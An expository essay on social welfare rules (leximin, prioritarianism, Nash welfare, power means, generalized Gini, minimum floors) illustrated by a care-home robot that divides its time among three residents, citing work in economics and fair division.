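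The second step may fail when the robot can't split a task. If Ben and Cora both have 10 units and the robot has one visit left, it can raise only one of them, so it has to compare complete outcomes. Suppose the visit would bring Ben to 20 or Cora to 15. Under leximin, the robot visits Ben, because the lowest utility is 10 either way and the next lowest is 20 rather than 15.

### The condition that leads to leximin

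The economist Peter Hammond proposed a condition, now called Hammond equity, for changes that affect only two people. If the worse-off person gains, the better-off person loses, and their order stays the same, the new outcome must be at least as good as the old one. The size of the loss doesn't matter. Under Hammond equity, a move from 66, 44 and 22 units to 37, 44 and 23 therefore leads to an outcome at least as good, although Ana loses 29 units and Cora gains only 1.

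Bosmans and Ooghe (2013), in *A characterization of maximin*, describe this as approving a transfer no matter how "leaky" it is. They report Hammond's 1976 proof that leximin is the only ranking that satisfies Hammond equity, anonymity and the strong Pareto principle, which holds that an outcome is better if somebody gains and nobody loses.

Hammond equity concerns two people at a time, but it leads to absolute priority for the worst-off person over any number of others. Suppose three people have utilities of 10, 100 and 100. Under Hammond equity, a change to 10.5, 12 and 100 is acceptable, and it affects only the first two people. A further change to 11, 12 and 12 is also acceptable, and it affects only the first and third. In total, one person has gained 1 unit and two people have lost 88 each. The same method works with a thousand people, because the first person's gain can be split into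 as many small steps as necessary. *Equity in Two Person Situations* (Hammond, 1979) generalizes this result, showing that, under certain assumptions, a rule that treats two-person conflicts equitably must treat all conflicts equitably in the same sense.

d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, reached leximin without assuming Hammond equity. They suppose that a planner can tell who is better off but can't compare the sizes of different people's gains. The planner also respects anonymity and strong Pareto, ignores irrelevant alternatives, and does not let people who are indifferent between all the options affect the choice.

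If only the order of the utilities is meaningful, the planner can't object that Ana loses 29 units while Cora gains only 1. Stretching the scale between 22 and 23 and shrinking it between 37 and 66 preserves the order but makes Cora's gain look larger than Ana's loss. The planner must therefore settle every conflict of this form the same way, always favoring either the worse-off person or the better-off person. Ruling out the ranking that always favors the better-off person leaves only leximin.

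A utilitarian rejects Hammond equity because she thinks whether Cora should gain depends on how much Ana loses. She also rejects the second derivation's premise that gains can't be compared. D'Aspremont and Gevers show that if a planner can instead compare gains but not levels, anonymity, strong Pareto and the independence condition lead to the sum of utilities.

d'Aspremont and Gevers thought that, if comparisons between people are possible at all, the natural assumption is that a planner can compare both levels and gains. Neither derivation then settles the choice. The care home example allows both comparisons, so a defender of leximin has to argue directly that Cora's 1 unit matters more than Ana's 29. Whether a robot could measure such things is a further problem.

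### People who are hard to help

Harsanyi tested maximin on cases in which the worst-off person can gain very little. In one, two patients have pneumonia, but there is only enough antibiotic to treat one. The drug would cure a patient who is otherwise healthy, or extend the life of a patient with terminal cancer by a few months. Harsanyi argued that the difference principle requires treating the patient with cancer, who is less fortunate, while common sense favors treating the other.

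The robot faces a similar choice if Cora's hearing worsens until a minute brings her only 0.01 units. Leximin then gives her all but about 33 seconds of the afternoon, and each resident ends up with 0.65 units. Equal time would give Ana 66 units, Ben 44 and Cora 0.22. If a minute brought Cora no benefit at all, leximin would leave her at zero and divide the afternoon between Ana and Ben, who would get 79.2 units each. Whether Cora gets nearly all the time or none therefore depends on a difference in benefit too small for most robots to measure.

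One reply is that the robot is measuring the wrong thing. Cora may enjoy its company even if she can't follow the exercises, in which case her true rate is higher than 0.01. This may often be right, but leximin is still just as extreme when a person really is almost impossible to help.

Rawls replied on moral grounds that passing over a person because others would benefit more treats that person merely as a means. Harsanyi found this forced, arguing that denying someone a resource they have no prior right to is different from using them for other people's purposes. He added that if it did count as using them, sacrificing one person's vital need to another's trivial one would be a worse case of the same wrong.

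Maximin also allows tiny gains to one person to outweigh large losses to many. Rawls considers the objection that a penny gained or lost by the worst-off could decide whether the better-off may gain a billion dollars. He replies that such choices won't arise in a society with equal liberties and fair opportunity, where the better-off gain in ways that also help others. He also says that social justice is not about dividing a quantity of something at will among particular people. But a robot divides its minutes among the people it serves in just this way, so this reply can't answer the objection for a robot that uses leximin.

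Even Harsanyi accepted maximin as an approximation for problems such as setting income tax, partly because it depends less on detailed comparisons of utility. The approximation is better in some cases than in others. When each resident's benefit grows with the square root of their minutes, leximin reduces the total benefit by only about 10%. With Cora's rate at 0.01 and no diminishing returns, it reduces the total by 99%, from 198 units to about 2.

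### Priority without absolute priority

Prioritarians also give extra weight to the worse-off, but they allow large enough benefits to others to outweigh a loss to the worst-off person. For example, if outcomes are ranked by the sum of the square roots of people's utilities, then utilities of 10, 100 and 100 (a sum of about 23.2) rank above utilities of 11, 12 and 12 (about 10.2).

This avoids the extreme results of leximin, but a designer still has to choose how strong the priority is. When Cora gains 0.01 units a minute, adding the square roots of utilities gives her about 8 seconds of the afternoon. Adding their logarithms, which is equivalent to Nash welfare, gives her 22 minutes. Both are prioritarian if the utilities measure well-being, and even stronger versions would give her most of the afternoon.

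Prioritarianism also differs from the view that equality is valuable in itself. Suppose again that Cora falls asleep after 10 minutes, and that the robot stops helping Ana and Ben once they have 10 units too. The result is equal, but nobody is better off than if the robot had kept helping Ana and Ben. People who value equality in itself must say that the equal outcome is better in at least one respect. The levelling-down objection is that it isn't better in any respect.

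The philosopher Derek Parfit used the objection to separate egalitarianism from prioritarianism. Egalitarians in this sense care about how people's lives compare, while prioritarians care about how badly off each person is, regardless of how others are doing. Prioritarians therefore see nothing good in the idle robot. An egalitarian can answer that equality is only one value among several, so leaving the robot idle is worse overall.

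Leximin avoids the levelling-down objection because it would keep the robot working. Maximin permits levelling down but never requires it. Bosmans and Ooghe show that leximin can increase inequality by common measures. It ranks utilities of 11, 11, 1,000 and 1,000 above 10, 100, 1,000 and 1,000 because the worst-off person has more, even though the gap between others is wider and the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, is higher.

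A weaker form of the levelling-down objection still applies when Cora is very hard to help. Compared with equal time, Ana then loses about 65 units under leximin and Ben loses about 43, while Cora gains only 0.43. This isn't strictly levelling down, because Cora benefits. But if the objection to levelling down is that it harms some people without helping others, a gain this small does little to weaken it.

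### What "worst-off" means for a robot

"The worst-off person" could mean the person who has benefited least from the robot or the person who has the hardest life. Gabriel uses both ideas, asking whether an AI system does the most it can for the least advantaged member "of that system" and discussing its effects on the worst-off members of society.

These can be different people. Suppose Ana learns the exercises quickly but is in constant pain and has no visitors, while Cora is hard of hearing but otherwise healthy, and her daughter visits every day. Before the robot arrives, Ana's overall well-being is 30, Ben's is 48 and Cora's is 130, measured on the same scale as the robot's benefits.

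| What leximin compares | Minutes (Ana, Ben, Cora) | Benefit from the robot | Overall well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit from the robot | 12, 18, 36 | 36, 36, 36 | 66, 84, 166 |
| Overall well-being | 30, 36, 0 | 90, 72, 0 | 120, 120, 130 |

Cora gets more than half the afternoon if the robot considers only its own effects, but none of it if the robot considers the residents' whole lives. Considering whole lives is closer to Rawls's concern with people's prospects in life. Giving Ana less time than Cora is also hard to defend if Ana is in pain and alone.

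But to compare whole lives, a robot would need to know about the residents' health, families and state of mind, which they may not want to share. It would also give a resident less time whenever their life improved for reasons unrelated to the robot. In this example, Cora loses her turn partly because her daughter visits. Comparing only the benefits the robot provides avoids both problems, and may suit a service in which every resident expects a share. However, the robot would then ignore hardships it did not cause, even when it could help with them.

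## The case for maximizing the product of benefits

A robot has to compare the sizes of different people's gains to maximize the sum of benefits, and how well off they are to follow leximin. Maximizing Nash welfare requires neither comparison. If the robot recorded Cora's benefit in units half as large, all her numbers would double, but so would the product for every possible division of the afternoon, so the same division would still be best.

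### From bargaining to welfare

The product comes from a theory of bargaining. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two rational people should expect from a deal when both can gain by cooperating. Their utilities describe how they rank lotteries, as in Harsanyi's theorem, so each person's scale has an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit. Nash set both zeros at what happens if the two fail to agree, and left the units arbitrary. He then imposed three conditions on the solution:

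- No other available deal is better for both people.
- If the two people's positions are symmetrical, they gain equally. Nash took this to express equal bargaining skill.
- If some deals become unavailable but the solution isn't one of them, it remains the solution.

Only the deal with the largest product of gains meets all three conditions. Suppose Ana and Cora have 44 minutes of the robot's time to share, and neither gets any help unless they agree. Each minute gives Ana 3 units of benefit or Cora 1. Since the units are arbitrary, we can divide Ana's benefit by 66 and Cora's by 22. A minute is then worth 1/22 to whoever gets it. Their positions are now symmetrical, so each gets 22 minutes.

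Most bargains don't become symmetrical so easily. Nash's proof rescales the utilities so that the deal with the largest product is worth 1 to each person. No other deal can then have a total above 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that deal and a large chance of the first would have a product above 1, which is the largest product possible. All the deals therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set whose totals are at most 2. The solution for that set is 1 each, and by the third condition it is also the solution for the original set.

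In Nash's example of barter, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack. If Bill kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4, which have a larger sum but a product of 56. The product is higher when Bill hands over the ball because doing so lowers his gain by a seventh but raises Jack's by a quarter.

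A bargaining solution picks one deal for two people. In *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (1979), the economists Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura turned it into a welfare function that ranks outcomes for any number of people. They judge outcomes by people's relative gains from a state as bad for everyone as one can imagine, rather than from a failed negotiation. A designer who uses their function doesn't have to assume that the residents bargain, or that a good bargainer deserves more of the robot's time.

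### Percentages instead of units

Maximizing the product of benefits is the same as maximizing the sum of their logarithms, and a given percentage change in a benefit changes its logarithm by the same amount whatever the benefit's size. A small percentage gain to one person therefore offsets a loss of about the same percentage to another. For example, a 10% gain offsets a 9.1% loss.

A robot that maximizes the product of benefits divides its time equally when each minute helps a person as much as the last. If Ana has 30 minutes and Cora has 10, moving a minute from Ana to Cora lowers Ana's benefit by 3.3% and raises Cora's by 10%, however much each of them gains per minute, so the product rises.

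Network engineers call this proportional fairness, according to *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019). When people share something that can be split as finely as they like, moving away from the division with the largest product never produces total percentage gains greater than the total percentage losses. For example, moving from equal minutes to the leximin division raises Cora's benefit by 14/22 and lowers Ana's by 10/22 and Ben's by 4/22, so the gains and losses cancel.

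When several people enjoy the same activity, maximizing Nash welfare can give that activity more time than others. *Cardinal Welfarism* (Moulin, 2002) describes people in a fitness room who share a radio and each like one station. Suppose a robot has an hour to play music for ten residents, of whom five like only waltzes, three like only hymns and two like only jazz. If all ten enjoy their own music equally, a utilitarian robot plays waltzes for the whole hour, and a maximin robot plays each kind for 20 minutes. A robot that maximizes Nash welfare plays waltzes for 30 minutes, hymns for 18 and jazz for 12, as if each resident had chosen the music for six minutes.

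Another of Moulin's examples has five listeners and five stations. Two listeners each like a different single station. The other three, who are more flexible, each like a different pair of the remaining three stations. Maximizing the sum never plays the first two listeners' stations. Under maximin, everyone hears something they like 2/7 of the time, or about 29%. Maximizing the product plays each station 20% of the time, so the flexible listeners hear something they like 40% of the time and the other two 20%. Moulin thinks the flexible listeners deserve some reward for being easy to please, though an egalitarian might ask why people with narrow tastes should hear less of what they like.

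Maximizing the product also removes one reason for residents to misstate how much they enjoy something. Under the sum, a resident gets more of their favorite music by claiming to love it intensely, and under maximin, by claiming to enjoy it only a little. Neither claim changes which choice maximizes the product, because each only multiplies that resident's utilities by a constant.

### The axioms that single out the product

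Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, adapted Kaneko and Nakamura's conditions to policies. They judge a policy by each recipient's expected return, and ask that a measure of fairness satisfy four axioms:

- Pareto optimality: a policy scores higher than another if it gives somebody a higher expected return and nobody a lower one.
- Anonymity: exchanging the recipients' reward functions doesn't change the score.
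- Continuity: if a policy ranks between two others, some blend of those two has the same score as that policy.
- Independence with neutrality: the ranking of two policies depends only on the ratio between each recipient's expected returns under the two.

Mandal and Gan prove that any measure satisfying all four ranks policies exactly as Nash welfare does, provided that every state has at least four available actions. They also tested two alternatives, the minimum and the generalized Gini function. The latter is a weighted sum that gives the worst-off recipient the largest weight and the best-off the smallest.

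| Objective | Pareto optimality | Anonymity | Continuity | Independence with neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash welfare | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Generalized Gini | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Nash welfare fails Pareto optimality, the test in the first row, when somebody's return is stuck at zero. The uniqueness proof covers only returns above zero. The generalized Gini function satisfies Pareto optimality only if every weight is positive.

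A small example shows how the axioms lead to the product. Ana and Ben could have utilities of (2, 8), (4, 4) or (8, 2). Going from (2, 8) to (4, 4) doubles Ana's utility and halves Ben's, and so does going from (4, 4) to (8, 2). By independence, the two comparisons must have the same result. If (4, 4) were better than (2, 8), then (8, 2) would be better than (4, 4), and therefore better than (2, 8). But anonymity requires (8, 2) and (2, 8) to be equally good. Assuming that (4, 4) is worse than (2, 8) leads to the same contradiction, so (4, 4) must be exactly as good as (2, 8), which has the same product, 16.

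The full proof uses continuity to match each list of returns with an equally good list in which everyone has the same amount. It then applies a result from 1976. The economist Dale Osborne showed that if more is always better, and multiplying any person's utilities by a constant never changes the ranking, the ranking must follow a product of powers of the utilities. Anonymity requires all the powers to be equal.

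### What a utilitarian or an egalitarian denies

The sum satisfies the first three axioms, so the argument against it depends entirely on the fourth. That axiom assumes scale invariance, because it depends only on ratios, and multiplying one person's utilities by a constant doesn't change them.

Mandal and Gan's counterexample, converted to whole numbers, has two recipients. The first policy gives them 40 and 40 units, and the second gives them 60 and 30. Multiplying the second recipient's returns by four changes these to 40 and 160 under the first policy, and 60 and 120 under the second. The ratio between each recipient's returns under the two policies stays the same. But the policy with the higher minimum changes from the first (40 to 30) to the second (60 to 40), and the policy with the higher sum changes from the second (90 to 80) to the first (200 to 180). The second policy has the higher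 product both times. Generalized Gini functions can also change which policy they rank higher, in a direction that depends on their weights.

Whether these switches are faults depends on why the numbers changed. If someone only replaced one arbitrary unit with another, nothing happened to the recipients, and the robot's choice should not change. But the second recipient may now really benefit four times as much from the robot. A utilitarian then thinks the robot should give that person's gains more weight than before. An egalitarian thinks it should turn to the first recipient, because the second is now far ahead under the first policy. Under the independence axiom, the robot's choice can't depend on either the larger benefit or the gap between the recipients.

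Moulin shows that each of the three main objectives has a distinct independence property. The sum is the only one whose ranking doesn't depend on where each person's zero is set, and the product is the only one whose ranking doesn't depend on the unit used for each person's utility. Leximin is the only ranking that respects the transfer principle and stays the same however a scale shared by everyone is stretched. A designer who accepts Mandal and Gan's fourth axiom has therefore decided that differences between people's rates of benefit should not count. This is easy to defend if nobody can measure those differences, but much harder if the measurements are reliable.

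### A guaranteed fraction for everyone

Mandal and Gan also show that with *n* recipients, the policy that maximizes Nash welfare gives each of them at least 1/*n* of what they would get under the maximin policy, as long as maximin can give everyone something.

The proof uses the same balance of percentages as proportional fairness. If each recipient's return under any other policy is divided by their return under the Nash policy, the ratios add up to at most *n*. None of the ratios is negative, so none exceeds *n*. This holds for every policy, so the proof shows more than the theorem states. Each recipient gets at least 1/*n* of the most that any policy could give them, including one that serves them alone. In the care home, each resident gets exactly a third of their maximum. Cora's 22 units are also well above a third of the 36 she gets under maximin.

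Cora could do much worse in other settings. Suppose the robot can lead a lively activity that gives Ana and Ben 10 units a minute and Cora nothing, or a quiet one that gives all three 0.1 units a minute. A maximin robot leads the quiet activity all afternoon, and everybody gets 6.6 units. A robot that maximizes Nash welfare spends about 44 minutes on the lively one, so Ana and Ben get 440 units each and Cora gets 2.2. Mandal and Gan use an example of this form to show that the guarantee cannot exceed 1/*n*. Many people would accept this trade, but Cora loses two-thirds of an already small benefit.

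The guarantee also weakens as the group grows, falling to a tenth with ten residents. It doesn't limit the gap between people, either. If Cora could get very little even with the robot to herself, a third of that may be almost nothing.

### Handing out whole items

A robot may also have to hand out things that, unlike minutes, can't be split. One test of fairness for such cases is envy-freeness, which requires that nobody prefers another person's share to their own. Each person judges all the shares by their own values, so the test doesn't involve comparing utilities between people. If all 66 minutes are used, only an equal split passes. Under leximin, for instance, Ana gets 12 minutes and would rather have Cora's 36.

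When items can't be divided, envy may be unavoidable, since two people who want the only radio can't both have it. Caragiannis and colleagues therefore use a slightly weaker test, envy-freeness up to one good. Under this test, Ana may envy Ben only if removing one item from his share would end her envy. They prove that an allocation with the largest product of benefits always passes this test and is Pareto optimal, provided that each person values a set of items at the sum of the items' separate values.

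Suppose the robot hands out 11 identical puzzle books, each worth 3 units to Ana, 2 to Ben and 1 to Cora. To maximize the sum, it gives Ana all 11. Under leximin, it gives Ana 2, Ben 3 and Cora 6, so each gets 6 units of benefit, but Ana would envy Cora even if Cora had one book fewer. To maximize the product, it gives two people 4 books each and the third person 3. The person with 3 books envies the other two, but wouldn't if they each had one book fewer.

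Taking turns to choose also passes the envy test, but when tastes differ it can leave everyone worse off than another allocation would. Suppose the robot has a radio and three oranges to give out. The radio is worth 5 to Ana and 10 to Ben, and each orange is worth 4 to Ana and 1 to Ben. If Ana chooses first, she takes the radio and ends up with one orange as well, for a total of 9, while Ben gets two oranges, for a total of 2. Both would prefer the allocation with the largest product, which gives Ana all the oranges (12) and Ben the radio (10).

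The proof starts by supposing that Ana would still envy Ben whichever single item he lost. Of Ben's items that Ana values, we give her the one worth least to him relative to its worth to her. That item made up a smaller fraction of Ben's original total than it does of Ana's new total. The product therefore rises, so the original allocation can't have maximized it.

Suksompong (2022), in *A Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare for Indivisible Goods*, proves that among rules that apply some function to each person's utility and maximize the sum of the results, only maximizing the product guarantees envy-freeness up to one good. This excludes maximizing the sum of square roots, for example. *Extending the Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare* (2023) extends the result to rules that maximize any function of people's utilities. *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (2026) shows that the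 product remains the only such rule even if the test allows people to discount any fixed number of goods instead of just one.

The fair-division website Spliddit began maximizing the product of benefits in May 2016. Its previous method first looked for an allocation without envy and, if there was none, fell back on weaker guarantees. A user tried that method on five equally valuable items for three people and asked why one person got three items and the others one each. Maximizing the product gives shares of two, two and one. In 1,281 real cases from the site, Caragiannis and colleagues compared each person's share under the product with what that person could secure by dividing the items into one bundle per person and taking the worst bundle. Everyone got at least that much in more than 95% of cases, and at least three-quarters of it in all of them.

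These results are the best argument for the product that doesn't depend on Mandal and Gan's fourth axiom, but the argument works only if we care about envy in this sense. A defender of leximin can accept that Ana envies Cora's six books, because Ana benefits as much from her two books as Cora does from six. The theorem also fails for some kinds of items. When items are worth more together than apart, such as a radio and its batteries, there may be no allocation that is both Pareto optimal and envy-free up to one good. When each extra item adds less benefit than the last, maximizing the product guarantees only a weaker version of the envy test, which counts how much another person's items would add to the benefit of one's own.

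### When somebody must get nothing

If Cora is away for the afternoon, every division has a product of zero. Caragiannis and colleagues avoid this problem by first finding the largest group of people who can all benefit at once, and then maximizing the product within that group. Ana and Ben would get 33 minutes each.

The repair is less satisfactory when the robot has to choose whom to leave out. Suppose it can make only two visits and all three residents want one. Every pair is the same size, so the results of Caragiannis and colleagues hold for any pair and don't help the robot choose. If it picks the pair with the largest product, it visits Ana and Ben, and Cora will miss out every day unless the robot also considers earlier visits.

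Benefits close to zero cause a related problem. Doubling Cora's benefit from 0.01 to 0.02 units offsets halving Ana's from 66 to 33. A defender can reply that nobody should be left with almost nothing when the robot could prevent it. But a robot can't reliably tell 0.01 from 0.02, so a sensor error could determine how it spends half an hour.

### Burdens and the zero point

Robots also distribute burdens such as waiting, noise and chores. If two residents wait 2 and 3 minutes and the robot records these as utilities of −2 and −3, the product is 6. If both wait 10 minutes, the product is 100, so a robot that maximizes the product makes them wait longer. Minimizing the product of the waiting times doesn't work either, because the robot can bring it to zero by serving one person immediately and keeping the other waiting indefinitely. In *Settling the Score*, Elkind, Greger and colleagues (2023)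 left Nash welfare out of their comparison of rules for dividing time or money because they measured how far each result was from what people wanted, and Nash welfare has no natural equivalent for such losses.

One solution is to turn the burden into a benefit by subtracting it from some maximum. Lam, Aziz and Walsh (2023), in *Nash Welfare and Facility Location*, do this for a facility on a street of length 1, where a person's utility is 1 minus their distance from the facility. But Moulin points out that more than one maximum is reasonable, and that the choice greatly affects the result.

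The choice that maximizes the product can depend on where each person's zero point is set. Suppose a robot needs a waiting place on a 40-meter corridor, where Ana lives at one end and Cora halfway along. If each person's utility is 40 minus their distance from the robot in meters, the product is largest when the robot waits 10 meters from each of them. Suppose instead that each person's utility is zero when the robot is as far away as the corridor allows. Ana's utility stays the same, but Cora's becomes 20 minus her distance, and the product is largest when the robot waits at her door. The utilitarian choice doesn't depend on the zero points, because moving one adds the same amount to the total for every waiting place.

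Even when people agree on the zero point, the result may serve the person who lives farthest away poorly. With the method of Lam and colleagues, the worst-off of *n* people may get as little as 2/*n* of the utility that maximin would secure. There is no loss with two people, but with ten the loss can reach 80%.

A robot that provides only benefits needs a zero point too. The obvious choice is receiving no help from the robot, which is also the closest to Nash's failed negotiation. But if staff would otherwise have led the exercises, zero could be what each resident would have gained from the staff. Residents may also try to influence the choice. According to Moulin, under both the product and maximin, people always benefit if they get the robot to place their zero higher, because their gains then look smaller. So the product doesn't protect against residents who overstate how well they would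 manage without the robot, although it does protect against exaggerated enthusiasm.

### Equal time and unequal benefit

Under Nash welfare, Cora ends up with 22 units and Ana with 66. The care home example assumes that a unit is the same for everyone, so a defender of Nash welfare can't dismiss the gap by saying that the numbers belong to different scales. The defender has to argue instead that people are entitled to equal shares of the robot's time, and that it isn't the robot's job to equalize how much they benefit.

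Unlike a utilitarian robot, a robot that maximizes the product doesn't reduce Cora's time because of her deafness, but it doesn't give her extra time for being slower either. It would give her extra time for a fixed delay. If the first 10 minutes with Cora were spent setting up a hearing device, and every later minute brought her 1 unit of benefit, the robot would give her about 28.7 minutes and the others 18.7 each, so everyone would have the same amount of useful time. A designer who thinks Cora should also get extra time because she needs each exercise repeated would want a rule closer to leximin.

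Moulin suggests the answer depends on what the utilities measure. When people differ in their tastes, as with the music, the product is an attractive compromise. But if each station broadcasts news that a different listener needs from their hometown, equal satisfaction matters more. If five boats are sinking and a rescuer can reach only one, Moulin thinks the rescuer should go to the boat with the most people. By this reasoning, equal minutes suit a robot that entertains the residents, but not one that helps them eat, since Cora might need three times as long as Ana to finish the same meal.

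## Guaranteed minimums and adjustable compromises

Each of the main objectives has results that many people would reject. A utilitarian robot leaves Ben and Cora with nothing, and under leximin a robot may spend nearly all its time on somebody it can barely help. Many designers therefore combine concern for the total with some protection for the worst-off. Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, start from the intuition that the people in greatest need should have priority, "but not at unlimited cost". After a disaster, for example, repair crews restore power to the most households soonest by starting in the cities, but rural areas may then wait a very long time. Giving rural customers some priority seems fairer, as long as everyone else doesn't wait much longer. Every compromise needs a number for how much priority to give, and that number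 is hard to choose.

### From the sum to the minimum

The power mean of *n* utilities has one adjustable number, *p*:

M = [(*u*₁ᵖ + *u*₂ᵖ + … + *u*ₙᵖ)/*n*]^(1/*p*)

*Fair Dynamic Rationing* (2021) traces these functions to work that the economist Anthony Atkinson published in 1970. At *p* = 1 the power mean is the ordinary average, so maximizing it also maximizes the sum. The formula is undefined at *p* = 0, but as *p* approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which is Nash welfare. As *p* falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest utility.

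Suppose a resident of the care home gains *r* units a minute and has already had *t* minutes. One more minute for that resident raises the score in proportion to *r*ᵖ/*t*^(1 − *p*). The score is highest when this quantity is equal for all three residents, which happens when their minutes are proportional to *r*^(*p*/(1 − *p*)). At *p* = 1/2 the exponent is 1, so their minutes are proportional to their rates of 3, 2 and 1.

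| *p* | Minutes (Ana, Ben, Cora) | Utilities (Ana, Ben, Cora) | Sum | Acceptable loss to Ana per unit gained by Cora, if Ana has twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66, 0, 0 | 198, 0, 0 | 198 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 33, 22, 11 | 99, 44, 11 | 154 | 1.4 |
| 0 | 22, 22, 22 | 66, 44, 22 | 132 | 2 |
| −1 | 16.7, 20.4, 28.9 | 50, 41, 29 | 120 | 4 |
| Falling without limit | 12, 18, 36 | 36, 36, 36 | 108 | No limit |

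Because Cora benefits slowly, she gets less time than the others when *p* is above 0 and more when *p* is below 0. If she is away and her utility is stuck at zero, a value between 0 and 1 still gives the robot a reason to help Ana and Ben, whereas Nash welfare does not. But such a value may protect her very little when she is there. At *p* = 0.9, for example, she gets about a fifth of a second.

The last column of the table comes from alpha-fairness, network engineers' name for the same family. *Operational Research* (2023) credits it to a 2000 paper by Mo and Walrand. Alpha is 1 − *p*, so it is 0 for the sum, 1 for Nash welfare and infinite for maximin. As Chen and Hooker explain, if Ana has *k* times as much as Cora, a small gain to Cora makes up for a loss to Ana *k*^α times as large.

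When the robot moves a minute from Ana to Cora, Ana loses 3 units for each unit Cora gains. At *p* = 1/2, this is worth doing only while Ana has more than nine times as much as Cora, because the square root of 9 is 3. The robot stops at that ratio, when Ana has 99 units and Cora has 11. Choosing *p* therefore means deciding how much a better-off person may lose for each unit a worse-off person gains, and how quickly that limit should rise as the gap between them widens.

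Moulin shows that a few conditions lead to this family. Suppose a ranking is continuous and anonymous, and an option always ranks higher if somebody gains and nobody loses. If people whose utility is the same under both options don't affect how the two compare, the ranking must be based on the sum of some function of each person's utility. If multiplying everybody's utilities by the same positive number never changes the ranking, that function must be a power or a logarithm. The transfer principle then rules out values of *p* above 1. At *p* = 2, for example, utilities of 10 and 0 would rank above 5 and 5, because their squares add up to 100 rather than 50.

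The condition about multiplying everybody's utilities has a cost. It means that a planner must make the same choice in a crisis as in normal times if the crisis reduces every utility by the same proportion. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, reject this. Hospitals often treat the sickest patients first, but crisis guidelines favor those most likely to survive. Echenique and colleagues therefore propose rules that become more utilitarian as overall welfare falls. A simple version averages the mean utility and the lowest utility, and the weight on the lowest is the resulting score itself. Solving for the score gives:

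score = mean/(1 + mean − lowest)

Suppose two patients need the only ventilator, which would double either one's chance of survival. Without it, their chances are 20% and 40%. Treating the weaker patient gives each a 40% chance, for a score of 0.40. Treating the stronger one gives chances of 20% and 80%, for a score of about 0.38, so the weaker patient gets the ventilator. If the chances without it are only 5% and 10%, treating the weaker patient scores 0.10 and treating the stronger one scores about 0.12, so the choice switches to the stronger patient, which could not happen under any power mean.

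It isn't obvious that priority for the worst-off should shrink in a crisis. Echenique and colleagues also describe rules that increase this priority in a crisis, and they report that some governments have responded to crises by moving education money toward vulnerable students. A care robot that leads exercises may not need either kind of rule, because survival is not at stake, but a robot that delivers medication might.

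### Weights that depend on rank

The generalized Gini function sorts utilities from lowest to highest, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results:

G = *w*₁*u*₍₁₎ + *w*₂*u*₍₂₎ + … + *w*ₙ*u*₍ₙ₎

Here *u*₍₁₎ is the lowest utility, and the weights shrink from *w*₁ to *w*ₙ. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trains programs to maximize this function and credits it to the economist John Weymark. The function satisfies the transfer principle when the weights are positive and decreasing. It would become an average if the weights were equal, and maximin if all the weight were on the worst-off person.

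If the weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the robot in the care home gives Ana 26.4 minutes and Ben 39.6, which provides each of them with 79.2 units. Cora gets nothing, even though her utility has the largest weight.

If everyone has 36 units and the robot takes a minute from Cora, she loses 1 unit, which lowers the score by 0.5. The robot can use that minute to give Ana and Ben 1.2 units each. Their combined weight is also 0.5, so this raises the score by 0.6, for a net gain of 0.1. The weights and rates don't change as Cora loses more minutes, so the robot keeps making the trade until she has none left. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the same trade would lower the score by 0.6 and raise it by only 0.48, so the robot leaves everyone at 36 units.

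Apart from ties, only three divisions can be best in this example: all the time for Ana, equal benefits for Ana and Ben with none for Cora, or equal benefits for all three. A small change in the weights can switch the robot from one to another. Cora gets no minutes with weights of 0.54, 0.31 and 0.15, but she gets 36 with weights of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15.

These jumps occur because each minute does as much good as the one before. If each resident's benefit is the square root of their rate times their minutes, the weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 give Ana 14.4 minutes, Ben 21.6 and Cora 30. The function is therefore safer when returns diminish, and a designer who isn't sure they do should check what happens to the slowest recipient.

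An even simpler compromise is a weighted average of the sum and the minimum, with weight 1 − λ on the sum and λ on the minimum. Chen and Hooker point out that this is just a weighted sum that gives the worst-off person extra weight. In the care home, the robot also switches abruptly from giving Ana the whole afternoon to equalizing everyone's benefit as λ rises past 5/7.

The generalized Gini function also violates one of Moulin's conditions, because the utility of someone unaffected by a choice can still change which option scores higher. With weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, suppose the robot can give Ana and Ben either 10 and 30 units or 14 and 23. The second option scores higher if Cora has 0 units, but the first scores higher if she has 100, because her utility changes Ana's and Ben's ranks and therefore the weights on their utilities. An egalitarian may welcome this, since egalitarians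 care how Ana is doing compared with everyone else, including Cora.

### A floor under everyone

A designer can also promise everyone a minimum and maximize the total with what is left. A minimum-rate constraint guarantees each recipient a fixed share of the robot's turns. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* presents an algorithm with this constraint for a robot that is still learning how skilled its teammates are.

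In the care home, suppose each resident is guaranteed a floor of 11 minutes, a sixth of the afternoon. The other 33 minutes go to Ana, so the division is 44, 11 and 11, with utilities of 132, 22 and 11, totaling 165. Raising the floor by one minute takes two minutes from Ana, giving one each to Ben and Cora, and lowers the total utility by 3. With no floor, the robot is utilitarian. The highest possible floor is 22 minutes, which gives the same division as Nash welfare.

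Wireless networks use similar guarantees. *Opportunistic Temporal Fair Mode Selection and User Scheduling for Full-duplex Systems* (2019) requires that each user be active for at least a certain fraction of the time slots. Liu's *Opportunistic scheduling in wireless communication networks* distinguishes this kind of guarantee from one of minimum performance, a distinction that also matters in the care home.

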